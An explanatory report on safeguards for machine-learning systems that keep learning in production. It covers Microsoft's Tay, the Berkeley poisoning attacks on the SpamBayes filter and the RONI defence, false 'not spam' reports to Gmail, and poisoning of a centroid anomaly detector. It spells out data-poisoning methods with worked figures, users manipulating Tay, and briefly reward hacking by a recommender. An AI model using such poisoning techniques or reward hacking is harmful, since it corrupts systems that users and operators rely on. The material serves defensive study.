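# Safeguards for machine-learning systems that keep learning in production

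## How deployed systems keep learning and where safeguards act

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that a training process has adjusted to fit examples. In the simplest arrangement, training ends before release, and the developer ships a frozen model whose parameters stay the same until someone replaces it. Many other systems, including spam filters, recommendation feeds, fraud detectors and some chatbots, keep changing after release. Learning in production means changing a deployed system's parameters or stored knowledge using data that its users and surroundings supply during operation. Learning signal is any data the system learns from, such as a label, a rating, a click, a sensor error or a sentence that a user typed.

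Some operators periodically gather a day's or a month's data, train a new version of the model on it and replace the old one. Others update the model continuously as each piece of data arrives, so no clear boundary separates one version from the next. Frequent retraining blurs this distinction. The makers of Cursor, a coding assistant, retrain a model about every five hours. *Machine learning principles*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses "continual learning" for both approaches, defining it as any case in which data from operation affects a model's behaviour.

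Operators accept the risk because models that stop learning tend to become less accurate. One grocery company paid consultants to build a model that forecast demand for each item. It worked well at first, but after about a year its forecasts were too poor to use. Continuous updating also tends to be faster and more accurate than retraining from scratch. Google engineers report in O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production* that it improved accuracy over pure batch training in critical systems, and that training time grows with the day's new data instead of with the whole archive. The NCSC adds a security benefit, because a model that keeps changing is harder for attackers to target. However, continuous updating also lets people who may be untrusted influence the system's logic.

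### Microsoft's Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American, on Twitter and other messaging services. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes the official site, which said the bot was built from public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians, and promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. According to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*, Tay could also keep a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status, and Microsoft might retain anonymised conversations for up to a year.

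Within hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch. The company first explained that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Ingram, 2016, *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*). A spokesperson instead blamed users, telling eWeek of a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). Peter Lee, the corporate vice president in charge of Microsoft Research, gave the fullest statement on 25 March. He apologised, said that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, and took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. The BBC's Dave Lee pointed out in *Tay* that the statement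 did not explain what the vulnerability was.

That gap makes Tay a less clear example than its reputation suggests. Many of the offensive tweets came from users who typed "repeat after me" and had Tay echo whatever followed. Echoing requires no learning, and Microsoft has not said whether its engineers built the function or Tay learned it. Other replies were not echoes. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up", which could have come from that day's conversations or from the public data that Microsoft had mined before launch.

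MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, takes the firmer view. According to its entry, which PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces, Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data, hostile users skewed that data, and Tay then repeated their language unprompted to innocent users. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reports that Microsoft drew on its experience with Tay when it helped MITRE catalogue such threats, so this account deserves some weight. Still, Lee's statement did not specify whether tweets changed Tay's parameters, how soon, or after what review.

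On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online while testing it. The bot posted about drugs, then repeatedly sent near-identical tweets that reached the feeds of more than 200,000 followers.

### One update cycle and its three controls

A video site might retrain its recommender every night on the day's clicks. It first has to collect labels for the suggestions it made. Users seldom report a bad suggestion, so the site counts a suggestion as a failure if no click follows within a set time. A short window provides labels quickly but mislabels suggestions that users click later. Twitter's advertising team found in 2021 that most clicks on ads came within five minutes, but some came hours later. Other operators have to wait much longer for accurate labels. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it, and customers typically have one to three months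 to do so.

Next, software checks that values in the records fall within valid ranges, repairs or discards those that don't, and may drop data from sources the operator does not trust. For language systems, the NCSC suggests detecting hateful words, but warns that filters need regular review because adversaries find ways around them.

Any signal that survives goes into a staging buffer, the first of the three controls. There the signal, or a model trained on it, waits for checks before it affects users. The wait itself gives some protection. In guidance on AI data security, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes an attack on datasets built from Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots twice a month at known times. An attacker who edits pages just before a snapshot can get false text into the published copy before anyone corrects it, and by one analysis could poison as much as 6.5%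 of Wikipedia this way. If Wikipedia freezes edits for long enough to review them, the attacker must keep control of the text for longer. A staging buffer has the same effect on attacks through learning signal, but it also delays good signal.

The site then trains a candidate model, usually starting from a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the current model's parameters. The second control, bounded learning, applies at this step. It keeps learning within fixed limits, which engineers can set in two places.

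An update limit caps how far one example, one source or one training step can move the model. If each update can move the model by at most a distance *c*, *n* updates in the same direction can still move it by *n* × *c*. The cap therefore slows an attacker and gives someone more time to notice, but it does not limit how far the model can eventually move.

An output limit is a rule that engineers enforce outside the learning component to restrict what the system can output, whatever it has learned. For example, a heating controller could learn any policy and still be unable to set a temperature above 25 degrees. Such a rule puts a fixed bound on the system's behaviour, but only guards against dangers that someone could describe in advance. Tay apparently had an output limit. Ars Technica reported that it gave safe, canned answers on certain hot topics, including the killing of Eric Garner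 by New York police, but this did not prevent its reply about the Holocaust.

Before promotion (the decision to let the candidate take effect in the live system), engineers test the candidate on recent data kept out of training and on a reference set, or golden dataset, of curated test cases that it must pass. Fixed tests become outdated as the world changes, so O'Reilly's *Continual Learning and Test in Production* treats testing on live data as necessary too. In shadow running, also called a dark launch, the candidate receives copies of live requests while users see only the current model's answers. This protects users from a bad candidate, but it can't show how they would react to the candidate's answers. An A/B test assigns some users to each model and compares the outcomes. Gradual release gives the candidate a small share of the traffic and increases that share as long as the results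 remain acceptable.

The NCSC advises operators to test a retrained model as if it were new, because retraining can erase correct behaviour and change results most near the limits of the old model's competence. This is demanding for a system that produces several versions a day, a pace mentioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*. As a compromise, the NCSC suggests automating routine checks and having a person step in when a measurement differs from the previous version's by more than a set amount.

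Distribution monitoring, the third control, supplies such measurements. It tracks the statistics of incoming data, learned parameters or outputs, and raises an alarm when they shift. The video site might track what share of its clicks comes from each region and stop training if one region's clicks vanish overnight. Monitoring covers the whole cycle, from the first click to the promoted model's suggestions.

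If the promoted model causes problems, the last step is rollback, which returns the live system to an earlier saved state. According to the O'Reilly guide, many outages at Google began when teams deployed low-quality or incompatible models, and once those teams had practised rollback, engineers could contain later incidents within an hour. In one outage, however, newer models could not work with older serving software, and the same mismatch slowed the rollback.

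Restoring the old model is not enough in a system that keeps learning, because the bad data is still in the store and the next night's training will cause the same fault again. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a set of review questions for Microsoft's engineers, therefore asks whether a team can quarantine contaminated data, retrain the affected models and trace a fault to the point where it entered the dataset.

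Continuous updating shortens this cycle and removes some of its steps. When each click changes the live model directly, there is no candidate to test or promote unless the operator keeps a second copy running behind the first. Without a candidate, the operator has to rely mostly on screening, limits and monitoring.

### Four causes of bad learning

Data poisoning means supplying training data chosen to make a system learn something wrong, as spammers have tried to do with Gmail's filter. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of someone slipping inappropriate language into conversation records so often that a chatbot treats it as normal speech. Marshall and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, such as submitting a rival's antivirus program as malware so that a detector learns to block it, from indiscriminate attacks, which are meant only to ruin the data.

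Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives or in the relation it is meant to learn, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, people who searched for Wuhan before the pandemic mostly wanted travel information, but that was no longer true in 2020. Drift is the usual reason for letting a system learn in production, but it can also mislead the system, which may adapt to a temporary anomaly or lose what it learned about cases that have become rare. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's rule of thumb is that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests poisoning. The rule is weak because a patient attacker can poison the data slowly and drift can be abrupt. The agency's own list of causes of drift includes a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would happen overnight.

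In a feedback loop, a system's outputs shape its next training data. Suppose a music service ranks song A slightly above song B. Listeners click on what they see first, so A gets more clicks and the next model ranks it even higher. Eventually the small difference becomes a large one, even though listeners' tastes haven't changed. Hiring software can reinforce its own choices in the same way, because if recruiters interview only the applicants it recommends, it never receives evidence about the others.

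Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The video site uses clicks as a proxy for viewer satisfaction, but a recommender that learns to favour misleading thumbnails will also collect plenty of clicks. Screening for false data won't catch this because the clicks are genuine, so the operator has to measure something else or forbid the behaviour.

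### Why a healthy service can be learning badly

Operators of ordinary web services watch whether the service is up, how fast it responds and how often it returns errors. These measures are worth watching in machine-learning systems too. When two Google engineers reviewed 96 breakdowns of a large machine-learning pipeline, 60 had causes not directly related to machine learning. But these measures don't detect wrong answers. A translation service can meet its speed target and log no errors while returning bad French.

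Continued learning makes a fault harder to detect because the data that misleads the model may also be used to evaluate it. As a spam filter trains on poisoned labels, its predictions match those labels more closely. Its measured accuracy on incoming mail can therefore rise while it lets more spam through, and only labels from a source the attacker cannot reach would expose the problem.

Tay's launch would have looked like a success in traffic metrics, so someone had to read its tweets to find the fault. By 24 March, Tay had more than 50,000 Twitter followers and had sent over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016).

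## Spam filters that learn from mail and user reports

Spam filters were learning from strangers' messages long before Tay. Spammers keep changing their wording, so a filter has to retrain on recent mail, and spammers therefore write part of its training data. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) measured how much damage an attacker could do this way. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, chose SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, because it relied on learning alone.

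### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes learns by counting. It splits each training message into tokens, which are mostly words, and records how many spam messages and how many legitimate ones contain each token. Researchers call legitimate mail "ham". If the training set has *S* spam messages and *H* ham messages, and a word appears in *s* of the spam and *h* of the ham, its raw spam score is

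*P* = (*H* × *s*) / (*H* × *s* + *S* × *h*)

A word's score reflects how common the word is in spam compared with legitimate mail (ham). The score is 1 for a word found only in spam, 0 for a word found only in ham, and 0.5 for a word that appears in the same share of both.

With so simple a rule, a word seen once would get an extreme score on very little evidence. SpamBayes therefore mixes the raw score with a default score *x*:

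*f* = (*k* × *x* + *n* × *P*) / (*k* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of training messages that contain the word, and *k* sets the weight of the default. As *n* grows, the default matters less.

To judge a new message, SpamBayes uses up to 150 of the message's tokens, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores into one number between 0 and 1 with Fisher's method, a standard way to pool separate pieces of statistical evidence. By default, a message that scores 0.15 or less is ham, one that scores above 0.9 is spam, and anything in between is "unsure". Some mail programs put unsure messages in a separate folder, where people may overlook them, so Nelson and colleagues counted ham marked unsure as nearly as bad as ham marked spam.

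Suppose an office has trained SpamBayes on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones (ham), and a supplier's name appears in one of the spam messages and 20 of the ham. The name's raw score is 5,000 / (5,000 + 100,000), or about 0.05, which makes it good evidence that a message is legitimate. An attacker then sends the office 101 spam messages that contain the name, and the office trains the filter on them. The name now appears in 102 of 5,101 spam messages, so its score rises to 510,000 / (510,000 + 102,020), or about 0.83, which makes it evidence of spam.

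The scores of common words change much less. A word that appears in 2,000 ham messages and 500 spam messages starts at 0.20, and the same 101 messages raise it only to about 0.23. The attack depends on words rare enough for a hundred messages to outweigh the earlier ones containing them.

Every label in this example is correct. The attacker's messages are spam and the office marks them as spam, so more careful labelling would not help.

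### The Berkeley attacks

Nelson and colleagues assumed an organisation that regularly retrains SpamBayes, perhaps weekly, on all its users' mail. The attacker could write any message body but had little control over the headers, and the organisation always labelled the attack messages as spam. The attacker wanted the filter to block legitimate mail. People who keep finding real mail in the spam folder may switch the filter off and then see all the spam. A company bidding for a contract might also use the attack to get its rivals' bids filtered out.

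The mail came from the TREC 2005 corpus, a public test collection based on emails from the energy company Enron. It contains 39,399 legitimate messages ("ham") and 52,790 spam messages. The researchers drew training sets from it, added attack messages, retrained the filter and tested it on mail they had held back.

Their broad attack, which they called a dictionary attack, filled each message with a huge number of words to raise the score of almost every word a legitimate sender might use. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 10,000 messages in the training set, 101 attack messages of the Usenet kind, or 1% of the training messages, made the filter misclassify 36% of ham.

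The attack would be more visible than that 1% suggests. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. An operator who monitored only the number of messages from each source might miss this, but the number of words per message would jump. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged this but said attackers could adapt to checks on message size or word statistics, and they did not study how attackers and defenders would respond to each other.

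The other attack, called the focused attack, targeted a single message the victim had not yet received. An attacker who expects a rival's bid can guess some of its words, such as company, product and staff names, and put them in spam. The researchers picked 20 ham messages at random as targets and added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker could guess 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. The attack doesn't affect most other mail, so the victim has little reason to suspect the filter.

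### Reject On Negative Impact

The Berkeley group's main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), holds every message in a staging buffer and tests it before the filter may learn from it. The operator trains one small filter without the message and another with it, then compares their errors on held-out mail with known labels. If adding the message causes substantially more errors, the operator excludes it from training.

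In the 2008 test, each trial used 20 training messages and 50 held-out ones, with results averaged over five random draws. The test covered 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 repetitions of each of seven kinds of dictionary attack. Adding a dictionary message reduced the number of correctly labelled ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while adding an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. Any cut-off between those two figures identified every attack message without flagging any ordinary spam.

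This works partly because the training set is small. Adding one message to 20 can visibly change the filter, whereas adding one to 10,000 would have an effect too small to measure. But small training sets also make innocent messages look harmful. About half of the 50 held-out messages were ham, and training on one more ordinary spam message could stop the filter from correctly classifying more than a sixth of that ham.

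Two years later, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) reported a larger trial in *The security of machine learning*, using inboxes of about 1,000 messages and training and held-out sets of 100 messages each. They also replaced the hand-picked cut-off with a calculated one. They measured how much 50 messages from the original inbox changed the filter's accuracy, then rejected any candidate whose effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median. RONI again caught every dictionary message, but on mail with no attack in it, it threw out 2.8% of the ham and 3.1% of the spam.

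After losing those messages, the filter correctly labelled 87% of spam, up from 80%, apparently because some honest messages had made it less accurate. But its accuracy on ham fell from 97% to 95%. That trade-off is doubtful by Gmail's standards. Bursztein (2016), in *In-depth analysis of the lessons we learned while protecting gmail users*, explains that Google considers a good message in the spam folder worse than spam in the inbox, because users rarely look in the folder but can remove spam with one swipe.

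RONI was much less effective against focused attacks, catching 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. The table shows the share of target messages that the filter still labelled as ham when attack messages made up 1% of the training set.

| Target's words the attacker guessed | Labelled ham without RONI | Labelled ham with RONI |
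|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI can miss a focused attack because it only measures harm to mail the operator already has, and the attack targets a message that has not yet arrived. In the office example, 21 messages in 10,000 contain the supplier's name. If the office drew 100 messages at random for its held-out set, there would be about an 80% chance that none of them contained the name. The attack message would then look no worse than ordinary spam.

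Later researchers found the same limit outside email. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) tried RONI against targeted poisoning of a detector for malicious Android apps. It detected none of the poisoned examples in 97 successful attacks. They also built a version that checks each training example's effect on the attacker's target, which repaired 15% of the attacks. Even this result overstates the method's usefulness because the defender has to know the target in advance, as *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out.

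RONI has also done badly on models that predict a number instead of a category. In the tests in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), it sometimes left such a model less accurate than no defence at all. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) raises the more basic objection that RONI needs trusted data to test against. Clean data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and an attacker may poison it too. An operator with plenty of clean data could train on that alone. The objection is weaker for a spam filter, which needs fresh data because last year's trusted mail is a poor guide to this week's spam.

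RONI may also reject fresh data that the filter needs. When a user correctly reports a new kind of spam, the message may resemble ham more than it resembles earlier spam. If RONI rejects it, the filter would be slower to learn to recognize that kind of spam. Barreno and colleagues raised this possibility but could not say how often it would happen.

### What RONI costs at scale

In the 2010 experiments, training time increased about a hundredfold, although the researchers had not tried to make the code efficient. Google says Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. Testing each of them as in the 2008 experiment, with five extra trainings and 50 held-out messages per training, would take about 50 million trainings and 2.5 billion test classifications a minute. A provider could test only a sample, but it would then have to leave the other emails out of training or train on them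 untested.

Training SpamBayes involves little more than updating counts, but each training run of a neural network takes a lot of computation. Suciu and colleagues did not run RONI on their image classifier because they would have had to train more than 50,000 classifiers for each cut-off they wanted to try. *Efficient Data Selection for Multimodal Models via Incremental Optimization Utility* (2026) gives the general rule that measuring exactly what each of *N* examples contributes takes *N* complete retrainings.

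Researchers now often estimate a training example's effect instead of retraining the model to measure it. An influence function uses the slope and curvature of a trained model's error to predict how the model would change if one example were missing. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies this idea to models that summarise text. Its method scores the training examples of a model with 400 million parameters in under an hour on one graphics processor, then checks the meaning of the most influential 20% more closely. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) found that the standard method usually underestimates the effect of removing a set of examples, and proposes a correction that matches the results of actual retraining much more closely. These methods make something like RONI practical for large models, but an example whose individual effect is small can still get through.

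### Moving the thresholds instead

The other Berkeley defence, called the dynamic threshold defence, lets the poisoned messages into training and tries to correct for their effect by moving the filter's cut-offs. A dictionary attack raises the scores of ham but also tends to raise those of spam, so spam may still score higher than ham even when both have moved past the usual cut-offs.

The operator trains a filter on half the training messages and uses it to score the other half. For any cut-off *t*, *a* is the number of spam messages scoring below it and *b* is the number of ham messages scoring above it. The ratio *a* / (*a* + *b*) rises from 0 towards 1 as *t* increases. The researchers set the upper limit for ham where this ratio reached 0.05 and the lower limit for spam where it reached 0.95, and also tried 0.10 and 0.90.

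With these cut-offs, the filter never marked ham as spam at any strength of dictionary attack tested, and marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up just 1% of the training set. Users would have kept their legitimate mail but would have had to sort out the spam themselves.

### False reports to Gmail

Gmail's spam filter learns from user reports as well as from the mail itself. When people mark messages as spam or move them out of the spam folder, Google uses these reports to build better classifiers. The reports also give spammers a more direct way to interfere. Whereas the Berkeley attackers sent correctly labelled spam to make the filter block good mail, Gmail's attackers falsely report huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" so that the filter will let similar messages through.

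Bursztein (2018) reports in *Attacks against machine learning* at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, and says that some of the most advanced spam groups make them regularly. He does not say whether any of the four changed what Gmail delivered. He recommends three protections to anyone designing such a system but does not give Gmail's own settings.

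One safeguard is to stop a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data. Bursztein suggests either capping the number of examples each user can contribute or giving each user's reports less weight as that user submits more. Inspecting reports one at a time is a weak substitute, because an ordinary message can have a false label. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes this difficulty with defences that look for unusual data points.

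Suppose that in one week 100,000 honest users send two reports each, and a group with 50 accounts sends 4,000 from each. Each side sends 200,000 reports, so the group supplies half the reports the filter learns from. A cap of ten reports per user leaves the honest users unaffected but reduces the group to 500 reports, or about 0.25% of the total. Giving less weight to each additional report from the same user works nearly as well. If a user's first report counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third and so on, 4,000 reports from one account count as much as about nine full reports.

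| Rule | Accounts the group controls | Group's share of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50 | 50% |
| Ten reports per user | 50 | 0.25% |
| Decaying weights | 50 | 0.3% |
| Ten reports per user | 20,000 | 50% |

The last row is the weak point. A cap limits what an attacker can do with each account, so the attacker has to get more accounts. Bursztein notes that limits on how often each account or address can act have helped create busy black markets for both.

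Spammers had large numbers of accounts well before 2017. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examined four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages. The researchers used clustering, which groups accounts together instead of judging each one alone, and identified 1.1 million accounts that appeared to be compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. That many accounts could do damage with one vote each, which no workable cap on individual users would stop. Clustering is a form of distribution monitoring, and a cap needs to be combined with something like it.

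### Testing the retrained filter

Bursztein's other two protections act on the retrained classifier. Engineers can compare it with the previous one on the same traffic, for example through shadow running, to see how much has changed. Suppose that successive versions of a filter usually disagree on two messages in every thousand, and tonight's version disagrees with yesterday's on 30. The increase alone doesn't show which version is right, since a real wave of new spam could also cause it. But if most of the 30 are messages that the old filter blocked and the new one would deliver, and they come from a handful of senders, the engineers have good reason to delay promoting the new version.

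An attacker can stay under such a limit by changing the filter's decision on one more message per thousand each night, which adds up to 30 per thousand in a month. Comparing each candidate filter with a version from several weeks ago, as well as with yesterday's, would reveal some of this gradual change.

Bursztein recommends testing against a fixed reference set of known attacks and representative normal mail. RONI runs a similar test for every message, whereas a reference set is used to test the whole candidate filter once. This takes far less computation, but a failed test shows only that something in the new data did harm, and engineers still have to find it before they can safely train again.

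Whether a reference set catches poisoning depends mainly on how much mail the poisoning affects. If poisoning makes the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, as in the 2008 experiment, a random sample of ten legitimate messages has a 99% chance of including at least one that the filter gets wrong. If the poisoning affects one message in a million, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance. Curators can improve those odds by adding mail that attackers are likely to target, such as messages from banks, but they can't include messages that haven't been written yet, such as a future bid.

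NIST (2025) draws the same distinction in its guide to attacks on machine learning. Broad poisoning can usually be detected with standard measures of accuracy, while targeted attacks are "notoriously challenging to defend against". For targeted attacks, NIST suggests measures such as controlling access to training data and recording where the data came from. A mail provider can follow this advice only in part, because anyone can send mail.

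### How filters have changed since

Small filters trained on one office's mail are no longer typical. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes a move from shared blocklists to classifiers trained on mail from many customers, and then to a market where Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo handle a substantial share of the world's email. Pooling mail makes a dictionary attack much harder, because 1% of a very large training set is many messages.

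A large volume of mail does not necessarily protect rare words. Suppose a provider used the SpamBayes formula on 500 million messages of each kind, and the supplier's name still appeared in only 20 ham messages and one spam. The attacker's 101 messages would raise the name's score to about 0.84, almost the same as before, because the formula depends on how often the word has appeared in each kind of mail, not on how much other mail there is.

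By 2018 Gmail went beyond word counts by combining a system that tracks senders' reputations, a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other techniques that Bursztein did not name. An attacker who shifts one of these still has to get past the others. Some of the improvements Google announced later address a different problem, spam disguised to get past a filter without changing it. TechRadar's *Google unveils new next generation security system* reports that RETVec, a component that handles altered spellings and lookalike characters, raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%.

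Google has also changed how it handles reports. In December 2024, its *Email scams surge over the holiday* announced a large language model, trained on phishing, malware and spam, that blocked 20% more spam and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before. Analyzing a reported message with a model can help show whether the report is plausible, which capping the number of reports cannot do. But the 1,000-fold increase refers to mail that users reported as spam, while the attackers in 2017 were reporting spam as legitimate mail. It is unclear whether Gmail still uses the protections that Bursztein described.

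## Intrusion detectors that retrain on network traffic

An intrusion detector monitors the traffic that reaches a computer or crosses a network and warns operators of attacks. Many detectors look for patterns that people have written down from known attacks. An anomaly detector instead learns what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever differs too much from it, so it can catch new attacks. Normal traffic changes with the time of day and the software in use, so the detector has to keep learning. Spam filters get labels from their users, but nobody labels this traffic, so the detector learns from whatever it has classified as normal. Anyone who can send it traffic can try to change what it classifies as normal.

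In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) worked out how far an attacker can shift one of the simplest detectors of this kind. The detector is simple enough to analyze exactly, and several real intrusion detection systems have used versions of it.

### A detector that learns from what it accepts

The detector turns each request into a list of numbers, such as how often each three-byte sequence occurs in it, and treats the list as the coordinates of a point. It stores a radius *r* and the average of past normal points, called the centre *c*. If a new point *x* lies further than *r* from the centre, the detector raises an alarm and leaves the centre unchanged. Otherwise, it accepts *x* and moves the centre slightly towards it. If the radius also updated automatically, attackers could poison it as well as the centre, so operators set it by hand after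 looking at false alarms.

When the centre *c* is an average over *n* points, a new point *x* moves it by (*x* − *c*) / *n*. An accepted point is within the alarm threshold *r* of the centre, so the threshold also limits how far each point can move the centre, to at most *r* / *n*.

Because the boundary moves with the centre, an attacker can shift it until it includes a request that currently lies outside. The attacker first sends harmless requests that lie just inside the boundary, on the side nearest the attack. The detector accepts each one and moves its centre and boundary slightly in that direction. After enough of these requests, the attack counts as normal. Checking requests one at a time would never reveal the problem, because each one passed the test that applied when it arrived.

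Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current centre. That is reasonable because anyone who can watch the same traffic can compute roughly the same average. They also assume that the detector started from clean data, which may be harder for an operator to guarantee.

### How memory changes the attacker's cost

If the detector keeps every point it has ever accepted, each new point counts for less than the one before. Starting from *n* normal points, the first attack point moves the centre by *r* / (*n* + 1), the second by *r* / (*n* + 2), and so on. After *m* attack points the total is

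*r* × (1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *m*)) ≈ *r* × ln((*n* + *m*) / *n*)

The attacker therefore needs about *n* × (e^*D* − 1) points to shift the centre by *D* radii, so the number of points grows exponentially with the distance. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph published this result in 2006.

Most practical detectors discard old data by averaging over a fixed window of *n* points, where each new point replaces an old one or a share of the old average. Because the divisor stays at *n*, every attack point moves the centre by the full *r* / *n*, so a shift of *D* radii takes only *n* × *D* points. The table compares the two designs for *n* = 1,000.

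| Shift the attacker needs | Attack points if the detector keeps everything | Attack points with a window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 *r* | 197 | 180 |
| 1 *r* | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 *r* | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 *r* | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

Giving the detector unlimited memory makes an attack on a distant target take about 30 times as much effort, but makes almost no difference for a near one. Near targets are the realistic case, since the furthest of 20 real attacks in Kloft and Laskov's tests on web traffic lay about 0.18 radii outside the boundary.

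Unlimited memory also defeats the purpose of learning in production, because the longer a detector has run, the more slowly it adapts. Suppose a website redesign changes what normal requests look like after a detector has learned from *N* requests. After *k* more requests, the centre has moved *k* / (*N* + *k*) of the way to the new average, so it gets halfway only when *k* equals *N*. A detector that had run for a year would need another year to get halfway, whereas one that kept only the latest 1,000 requests would reach the new average after 1,000 requests. The delay can make a detector worthless. Researchers who compared two sets of recordings from the same industrial control testbed found that drift between them could make a detector trained on the older set useless.

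Neither design handles a sudden legitimate change of more than *r*. Both would reject the new traffic, learn nothing from it and keep raising false alarms until an operator intervened.

Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. Doubling the window size *n* doubles the number of points the attacker needs, but it also doubles the time the detector takes to adapt to a legitimate change in traffic.

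A more selective rule for removing old points does not avoid the trade-off. One such rule removes the stored point most similar to the new one, in the hope that attack points will mostly replace each other. In simulations with a window of 100 points, the centre still moved at a steady rate, and when each point had many coordinates, it moved faster than under the simplest rule. On real web requests, with a window of 250 points, the attacker succeeded after sending a number of points equal to between 2% and 35% of the window size.

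### When the attacker shares the traffic

These figures are for a detector that receives traffic only from the attacker. On a working website, legitimate requests also keep arriving and move the centre back.

Let *ν* be the attacker's share of the traffic, and suppose the centre has already moved by *D* radii. The attacker's points push it outward by *ν* × *r* / *n* per request on average. Honest points, which still cluster around the old centre, pull it back by (1 − *ν*) × *D* × *r* / *n*. The further the centre has moved, the harder they pull, and the two effects balance when

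*D* = *ν* / (1 − *ν*)

The attacker's share of the traffic caps how far the centre can move on average, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can shift it by about 0.05 radii, one with 20% by 0.25, and one with half by a full radius. This is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on each update, which only slows the attack.

The ratio *ν* / (1 − *ν*) is the number of attack requests per honest request. To hide an attack that lies 0.179 radii outside the boundary, an attacker has to send more than 179 requests for every 1,000 honest ones. This protects busy sites better than quiet ones, because the attacker would need a conspicuous 179,000 requests a day on a site with a million honest ones, but only 179 on an internal server with 1,000, which hardly anyone would notice. A cap on each source, like those for spam reports, can lower *ν* on a quiet server, but it has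 the same weakness against attackers who control many sources.

The calculation has a gap, because it assumes that the detector always accepts honest points. As the centre moves, some honest requests on the far side fall outside the boundary. The detector rejects them, they stop pulling the centre back, and the attack speeds up. But each rejection is also a false alarm, so operators can count them. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second rule: if the share of honest points that the detector rejects exceeds a limit *α*, learning stops and the detector returns to a safe saved state. Under that rule, the average shift cannot exceed

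(*ν* + *α*(1 − *ν*)) / ((1 − *ν*)(1 − *α*))

For an attacker who controls 5% of the traffic and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, this comes to 0.058 radii. It would be 0.053 if the detector never rejected an honest request, so a tight limit on false alarms keeps the result close to what it would be with none.

| What the attacker controls | Limit on the shift, in radii, after *m* attack points |
|---|---|
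| All traffic, detector keeps every point | ln(1 + *m*/*n*), which grows without end but ever more slowly |
| All traffic, fixed window | *m*/*n*, which grows steadily without end |
| A share *ν* of traffic, fixed window | *ν*/(1 − *ν*) on average, for any *m* |
| A share *ν*, with false alarms held under *α* | slightly above *ν*/(1 − *ν*) on average, for any *m* |

To check the theory, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany and took 20 real attacks from Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to break into systems. They trained the detector on 1,000 normal requests and set its radius to reject 0.1% of normal traffic. The attacks lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. According to the formula, an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to hide them.

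Simulated attacks came close to those predictions. One of the furthest attacks, against Microsoft's web server software, had a predicted threshold of 15.2%. In simulation, it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. The nearest attack, with a predicted threshold of 5.5%, failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%.

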